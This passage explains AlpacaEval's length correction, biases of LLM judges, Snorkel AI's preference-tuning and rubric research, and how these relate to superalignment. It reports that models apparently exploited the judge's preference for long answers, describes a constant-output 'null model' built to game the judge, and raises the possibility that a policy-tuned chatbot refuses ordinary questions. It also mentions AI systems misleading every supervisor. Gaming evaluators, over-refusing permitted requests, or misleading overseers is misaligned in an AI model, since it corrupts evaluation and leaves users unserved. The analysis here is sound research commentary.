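Before the correction, systems that used PairRM held second, third and fourth place, and each then dropped eight places. All three wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo, while the proprietary models that overtook them wrote much shorter ones. Most of the change came from the proprietary models' scores rising by 9 to 15 points, while Snorkel's fell by about 5. By 9 April, Snorkel reported that its entry was in 12th place. New entries probably account for the further drop of two places.

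Dubois and colleagues note that open-source models trained with RLHF were among those that fell most, and say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's preference for length. Snorkel may not have done this deliberately, since it trained its model on PairRM's rankings, not the AlpacaEval judge's.

The exact ranks mean less than the scores, because less than two points separated Snorkel's tenth place from 14th after the correction. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how reliable such rankings are by rerunning AlpacaEval 2.0 on ten newer models, using raw win rates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. The main cause was the limited number of instructions, so even a perfectly consistent judge could not have separated them.

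The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same comparison. Ayyagari ran each comparison ten times with settings meant to make the output repeatable, but any two runs disagreed on an average of 5.3% of verdicts. These differences largely cancelled out over the 805 instructions, and no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it.

### The dispute over LLM judges

The main argument for using an LLM judge is that it is faster and cheaper than human raters. When AlpacaEval was developed, a thousand comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours of work. The original GPT-4 judge made a thousand comparisons for $13.60 in 24 minutes, and a full run of AlpacaEval 2.0 costs less than $10. The GPT-4 judge also agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, while a single human rater agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time.

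That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%. When two answers differed noticeably in length, the human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge 68%. AlpacaEval's developers suspect that the raters' preference for longer answers reflects how the ratings were collected more than what people really want, since their crowd workers often seemed to put style ahead of factual accuracy.

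In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem goes well beyond length. They asked judges to rate answers on Arena-Hard, the similar test on which Snorkel's model also improved, both overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This alone doesn't prove that style drives the overall score, because a judge's overall assessment of an answer may also affect how it rates style.

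Their second experiment gives more direct evidence. They altered every answer from one high-scoring model in a particular way and had a judge score the results again:

| Change to the answers | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The model that rewrote the answers had instructions to keep every factual claim, yet compressing the answers lowered their scores almost five times as much as adding a serious error. This fits the results for Snorkel's model, which improved on tests with an LLM judge but got worse at math word problems. Feuer and colleagues also found that Arena-Hard scores correlate only weakly with scores on tests that have known correct answers. The same is partly true of Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, so some of the mismatch comes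 from human preferences.

However, a longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) varied GPT-4 Turbo's answers to separate the effect of length from that of information. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%. Padding answers with broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate, while asking for a thorough answer covering all relevant aspects raised it. They conclude that the judge rewards length mainly because longer answers usually carry more information.

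If a model's answers are longer where they contain more useful content, the length-control regression may treat some of that content's benefit as an effect of length and remove it from the score. Hu and colleagues propose instead comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They applied this method to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The DPO versions still did better, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval. Snorkel's model also shows a smaller but still sizeable gain after length control.

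Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want answers compared at equal length. They tested it only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one prompt for the judge, and did not try to fix other problems with LLM judges, such as a possible tendency to favour their own answers. In a small check with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as alternative judges, this tendency did not change the ranking of the five models tested. Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

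### Do newer judges still prefer long answers?

The latest studies disagree, probably because they measure different things. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, or practically zero. They stress that they used only one set of judging instructions. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both from spring 2024, also showed almost no length bias, so newer models are unlikely to fully explain the low figures.

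*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length more directly, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of the five judges, including a Llama model, clearly preferred the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was missing part of its content, all five usually chose the complete one. A length correction fitted to one judge may therefore be the wrong size for another, or even shift scores in the wrong direction.

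Other biases remain. Norman and colleagues found that some judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The worst, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so this bias doesn't systematically help one model, but it still adds noise. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare answers to AlpacaEval's instructions in both orders, and discarded 58.3% of the cases because the verdict changed with the order.

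They also found that AlpacaEval matched human votes much less closely than in 2024. Across 23 models, its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.746 with length control and 0.761 without it, a difference that means little with so few models. The drop from 0.98 in 2024 has more than one possible cause, because the models were different and the Arena ranking they used was adjusted for style.

### Is AlpacaEval still in use?

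The public leaderboard is out of date, but researchers still use the test. Klu, a software vendor, says in its guide *What is AlpacaEval?* that the official results were last updated on 27 December 2024 and include no leading models from 2025 or 2026. The developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones.

Even with the length correction, models could score well on the final leaderboard for reasons other than the quality of their answers. The highest length-controlled score, 86.5%, belongs to a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the instruction, which researchers built to show that the judge can be manipulated. Among the ordinary entries, a fine-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 76.7%, far above the 57.5% that GPT-4o had scored in July 2024.

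Researchers still use AlpacaEval, mainly to compare training methods. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and the judge's verdicts on twelve models to test a statistical method.

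## Snorkel's other research on data for alignment

### Programmatic alignment and a bank's chatbot

A high score on AlpacaEval is little evidence that a chatbot will follow a bank's rules. Snorkel AI's April 2024 post about the leaderboard described, for example, a chatbot for finance or insurance customers that must never give anything resembling personal financial advice. The company said it probably wouldn't use PairRM for such customers, because only their own experts know what a good answer is.

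Snorkel AI proposed programmatic alignment for these cases. The bank's experts write rules that label answers, and those labels are used to train a reward model that picks the pairs for DPO. *Programmatically scaling human preferences and alignment in GenAI* (Tran, 2024) lists three kinds of rule: text patterns, questions put to another language model, and scores from existing specialised models, such as toxicity detectors. Experts also label a small set of answers by hand to check the rules.

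Suppose a customer writes, "I'm 58 and have $40,000 in savings. Should I buy shares?" The chatbot answers, "At 58, half in shares is about right. A licensed adviser can set it up." This is personal advice with a respectable ending. Three invented rules vote on it:

| Rule | Accuracy | Vote | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for phrases such as "you should buy" | 70% | Acceptable | +0.85 |
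| Asks a language model whether the answer recommends something based on the customer's circumstances | 90% | Unacceptable | −2.20 |
| Looks for a referral to a licensed adviser | 80% | Acceptable | +1.39 |

If the rules make mistakes independently and the two labels are equally common, a rule with accuracy $a$ adds or subtracts $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Here the two crude rules cancel out the good one, leaving a total of +0.04, which the logistic function converts to a 51% chance that the answer is acceptable. An expert who noticed this in the hand-labelled set could add a rule that flags answers repeating the customer's age or savings. If that rule were 85% accurate, it would subtract 1.73 and lower the probability to 15%.

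A reward model trained on thousands of such labels can also score answers that the rules don't cover. For a new question, it should rank a general explanation of the risks of shares above a personal recommendation. DPO then uses the explanation as the chosen answer and the recommendation as the rejected one, which makes recommendations less likely relative to explanations. This doesn't guarantee that recommendations never appear, so a bank that wants none would still have to check what its chatbot sends.

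### Curating instructions, and a first test of the idea

The January 2024 release used an off-the-shelf ranker, so it tested only the second half of this proposal, DPO on responses ranked by a reward model. Snorkel AI said in the announcement that it was still working on public demonstrations of the full pipeline for business uses.

The first half grew out of an earlier project by Tran and Chris Glaze on instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on example prompts and responses). In July 2023, two developers spent a day labelling responses from Dolly and Open Assistant, two public datasets, as high or low quality. Their rules favoured responses that used lists, thanked the user or were close in meaning to the question, and marked down responses that answered a question with another question. They also built a model to sort prompts by task, so that a rule about length could differ between summaries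 and conversations.

The team trained a quality model on these labels and used it to select a subset of the data. RedPajama, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored 3.5 to 10 points higher when trained on the subset than when trained on all the data. In his slides, Tran named neither the test nor the size of the subset, so the result is hard to interpret.

He then described using Snorkel's reward model for DPO. A chat model answered 10,000 prompts, the reward model supplied the preferences, and the chat model's AlpacaEval score rose from 77.80 to 85.20. With preferences from an Open Assistant reward model, it rose to 83.31. These scores are far too high for AlpacaEval 2.0, so they must come from the first version, which used a weaker opponent. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The improvement from DPO is therefore clear, but Snorkel's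 lead over the Open Assistant reward model could be due to chance.

Tran also compared ways of choosing training pairs. Using the best and worst answers gave a score of 83.96, compared with 81.49 for random pairs. The gap is small, but it may explain why the later training loop used only the top and bottom answers.

This experiment combined both halves of programmatic alignment but applied them to general chat. Its rules described an answer that most people would like, and several rewarded style, which LLM judges also reward heavily. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method can teach a model a bank's policy.

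Tran's closest example from a company was a Fortune 500 telecommunications firm, whose experts helped write rules to identify good customer-support responses that followed internal procedures. He reported a 17-point rise in F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score measures how well the system labels responses, not how well a chatbot trained on those labels behaves. Tran did not say how large the test was.

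### Enterprise Alignment

Later in 2024, Snorkel reported results for three industry chatbots in *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts*. The company called the work "enterprise alignment" and said each chatbot had needed less than five hours of data development.

| Chatbot | What Snorkel measured | Claimed gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Proper responses to requests that break the rules | 20.7 | 99% |
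| Insurance | Rejection of invalid claims | 12.3 | 98% |
| Healthcare | Assessment of whether conversations follow policy | Nearly 20 | Not given |

The method differed from the one Snorkel had announced in January, and its description includes no reward model. Templates captured experts' knowledge of a policy, such as a ban on analysts sharing information with only some clients, and a program used them to generate acceptable and unacceptable requests, with justifications for the model to learn from. The team varied the requests using a taxonomy, then trained the model on them with a combination of ORPO and SPIN. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) fine-tunes a model on the chosen answers while lowering the odds of the rejected ones, and needs no reference model. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) treats the target answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected, so it needs no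 ranker. When a policy changes, a company can run the new document through the same pipeline.

These figures are Snorkel AI's own claims, and the company did not publish a method that others could repeat. It did not release the data, name the starting models or give the number of test cases. It described the baseline for the finance chatbot only as "an off-the-shelf solution".

The 99% figure is hard to interpret without the test size. If the finance chatbot failed one request out of 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 5%, whereas ten failures out of 1,000 would almost certainly put the rate below 2%. Snorkel also did not say whether the test requests came from the same templates as the training data. If they did, the chatbot may have learned to recognise the templates. Snorkel AI advertises a published methodology and reproducible results on a page for its current data service,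 but it has not disclosed enough for anyone to reproduce these three results.

The insurance result is more informative than the other two in that Snorkel also reports "virtually no impact on valid claims". A chatbot could score 100% on invalid claims by rejecting every claim. Snorkel gives no equivalent figure for the finance chatbot, which could have become safer by refusing ordinary questions.

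### Does company policy lead to superalignment?

Snorkel connects its work on these chatbots to superalignment, which means making sure that future AI systems more capable than people remain aligned with human aims. The company compares working on superalignment now to designing seatbelts for flying saucers while cars still need safety improvements. It also claims that aligning today's models to a company's policies is a step towards aligning much stronger models to those policies, and eventually towards superalignment in general.

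Snorkel's work on data labelling relates to alignment through weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and outperforms that supervisor. Snorkel's founders developed a similar approach, in which a classifier trained with unreliable labelling rules can be more accurate than the rules.

But the bank's problem is easier than superalignment because an expert can read the chatbot's answer and tell whether it contains personal advice. Superalignment is about work that people cannot reliably judge, such as a huge program that might contain a deliberately hidden flaw. Snorkel's software relies on disagreement between its sources to expose errors, so it has trouble when they all make the same mistake. If the language-model rule had also mislabeled the chatbot's answer about shares, all three rules would have labeled it "acceptable", and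 the combined probability that it was acceptable would have been 99%. A system that could mislead every supervisor in the same way would produce the same kind of false confidence.

A company's policy can also conflict with other people's interests. An insurance chatbot that perfectly follows an unfair policy will reject fair claims. Snorkel could reply that the procedure works for any objective, including better ones, and will improve with practice on ordinary policies. That is plausible for the engineering, but experts who understood the policies supervised all three chatbots, so the results don't show what happens when a model knows more than its supervisors. The case for putting today's chatbots first doesn't depend on this, since their mistakes already affect customers.

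### From rules to rubrics

By 2025 Snorkel was writing less about labelling functions and more about rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, often with a weight for each. Like a labelling function, a rubric lets an expert's judgement apply to many answers. A criterion such as "explains the risks fairly" has to be interpreted, and training may require thousands of gradings. The grader is usually an LLM judge or a smaller reward model trained on labels from people or a judge.

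Snorkel AI's *The science of rubric design* (2025) recommends developing a rubric the way developers build a model. Experts and an LLM judge grade a fixed set of answers, and developers revise the criteria where the grades differ, then test the new version on held-out answers. Graders should agree with each other, but the rubric should also measure what the customer wants, because graders can agree perfectly about something trivial.

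Raw agreement can also mislead. If two graders each pass 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics Snorkel recommends, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. If the graders agree on 91% of answers, kappa is $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$, so their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect.

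The evidence in the post comes from other groups. On HealthBench, a medical test, physicians agreed on 55% to 75% of gradings, even though its developers had accepted only 262 of 1,021 applicants. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, giving an LLM judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement with people from 37.3% to 93.95%. Snorkel AI mentions internal experiments but gives no numbers from them.

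### Testing the rubrics themselves

Snorkel's researchers have published a more detailed study of how rubrics fail. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a test of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The researchers used a language model to introduce eight kinds of fault, such as missing criteria, vague wording, several requirements merged into one, and criteria that an answer could satisfy without doing the task properly. They applied each fault to half of the criteria in every rubric, and at two other levels of severity in 15 rubrics, making 720 damaged versions.

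They then calculated 17 signals for each version. One is the average content validity ratio, which comes from a 1975 method for checking psychological tests. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and $n_e$ of them say yes:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is +1 if everyone says yes and −1 if nobody does. The "experts" in this study were five personas played by GPT-5.5. For a task about emergency heart care, they included a cardiologist and a compliance officer.

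A simple classifier identified the fault from the changes in the signals 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to read a rubric and name its fault. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on examples of every fault and used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Claude saw one rubric at a time and also had to decide whether there was a fault at all. Developers checking a new rubric have no undamaged original, so they would need norms from many other rubrics, as Aich and colleagues acknowledge. Still, Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, which is a reason not to rely on a model's opinion.

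Developers could make rubrics worse by optimising for their average relevance score. Merging several criteria into one makes a rubric harder to apply, but it raised this score because a combined criterion relates to more of the task. A system rewarded for high average relevance would therefore learn to write long, convoluted criteria.

The study's most striking finding concerns weights. Here is an invented rubric for the bank's chatbot:

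| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes out of 5 | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no personal recommendation | 2 | 5 | +1.0 |
| Explains the general options | 5 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Is polite and well formatted | 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

An answer that gives forbidden advice but meets the other two criteria still scores 80%. The rank correlation between the weights and the panel's votes is −0.5, so the rubric tends to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less important.

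Aich and colleagues found a negative correlation in 10 of the 48 human-written rubrics for which they could calculate one. The average correlation across the 48 was only +0.195. Across all 60 rubrics, an answer that met every criterion except the least heavily weighted essential one would keep 95% of its score on average.

In those ten rubrics, the human experts disagreed with five GPT-5.5 personas, and the study does not establish which side was right. Some of the negative correlations may also be due to chance, since each criterion received only five votes. How much a faulty rubric harms the model trained on it is still unknown. The researchers have not yet compared models trained on sound and damaged rubrics, though they call this the obvious next experiment.

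### Expert data and benchmarks for agents

Snorkel's emphasis has since moved from chatbots for companies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. Snorkel AI introduced a service supplying expert-made data and a benchmark dataset for agents in *Building the AI data development platform for specialized AI*, which also announced a $100 million funding round. Its recent research includes LibraryDesignBench, in which one agent writes a code library and three others try to use it, with 242 programming problems across 15 design tasks. In October 2026, the company increased its funding commitment for open benchmarks from $3 million to $30 million. Its September statement, "Data 2.0 and the research era of AI data", announced its latest funding round and its ambition to use the money to build "the frontier lab for AI data". Review and labelling still make up 40% to 50% of Snorkel's data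 work, according to the notes for an interview with Alex Ratner on the podcast Chain of Thought.
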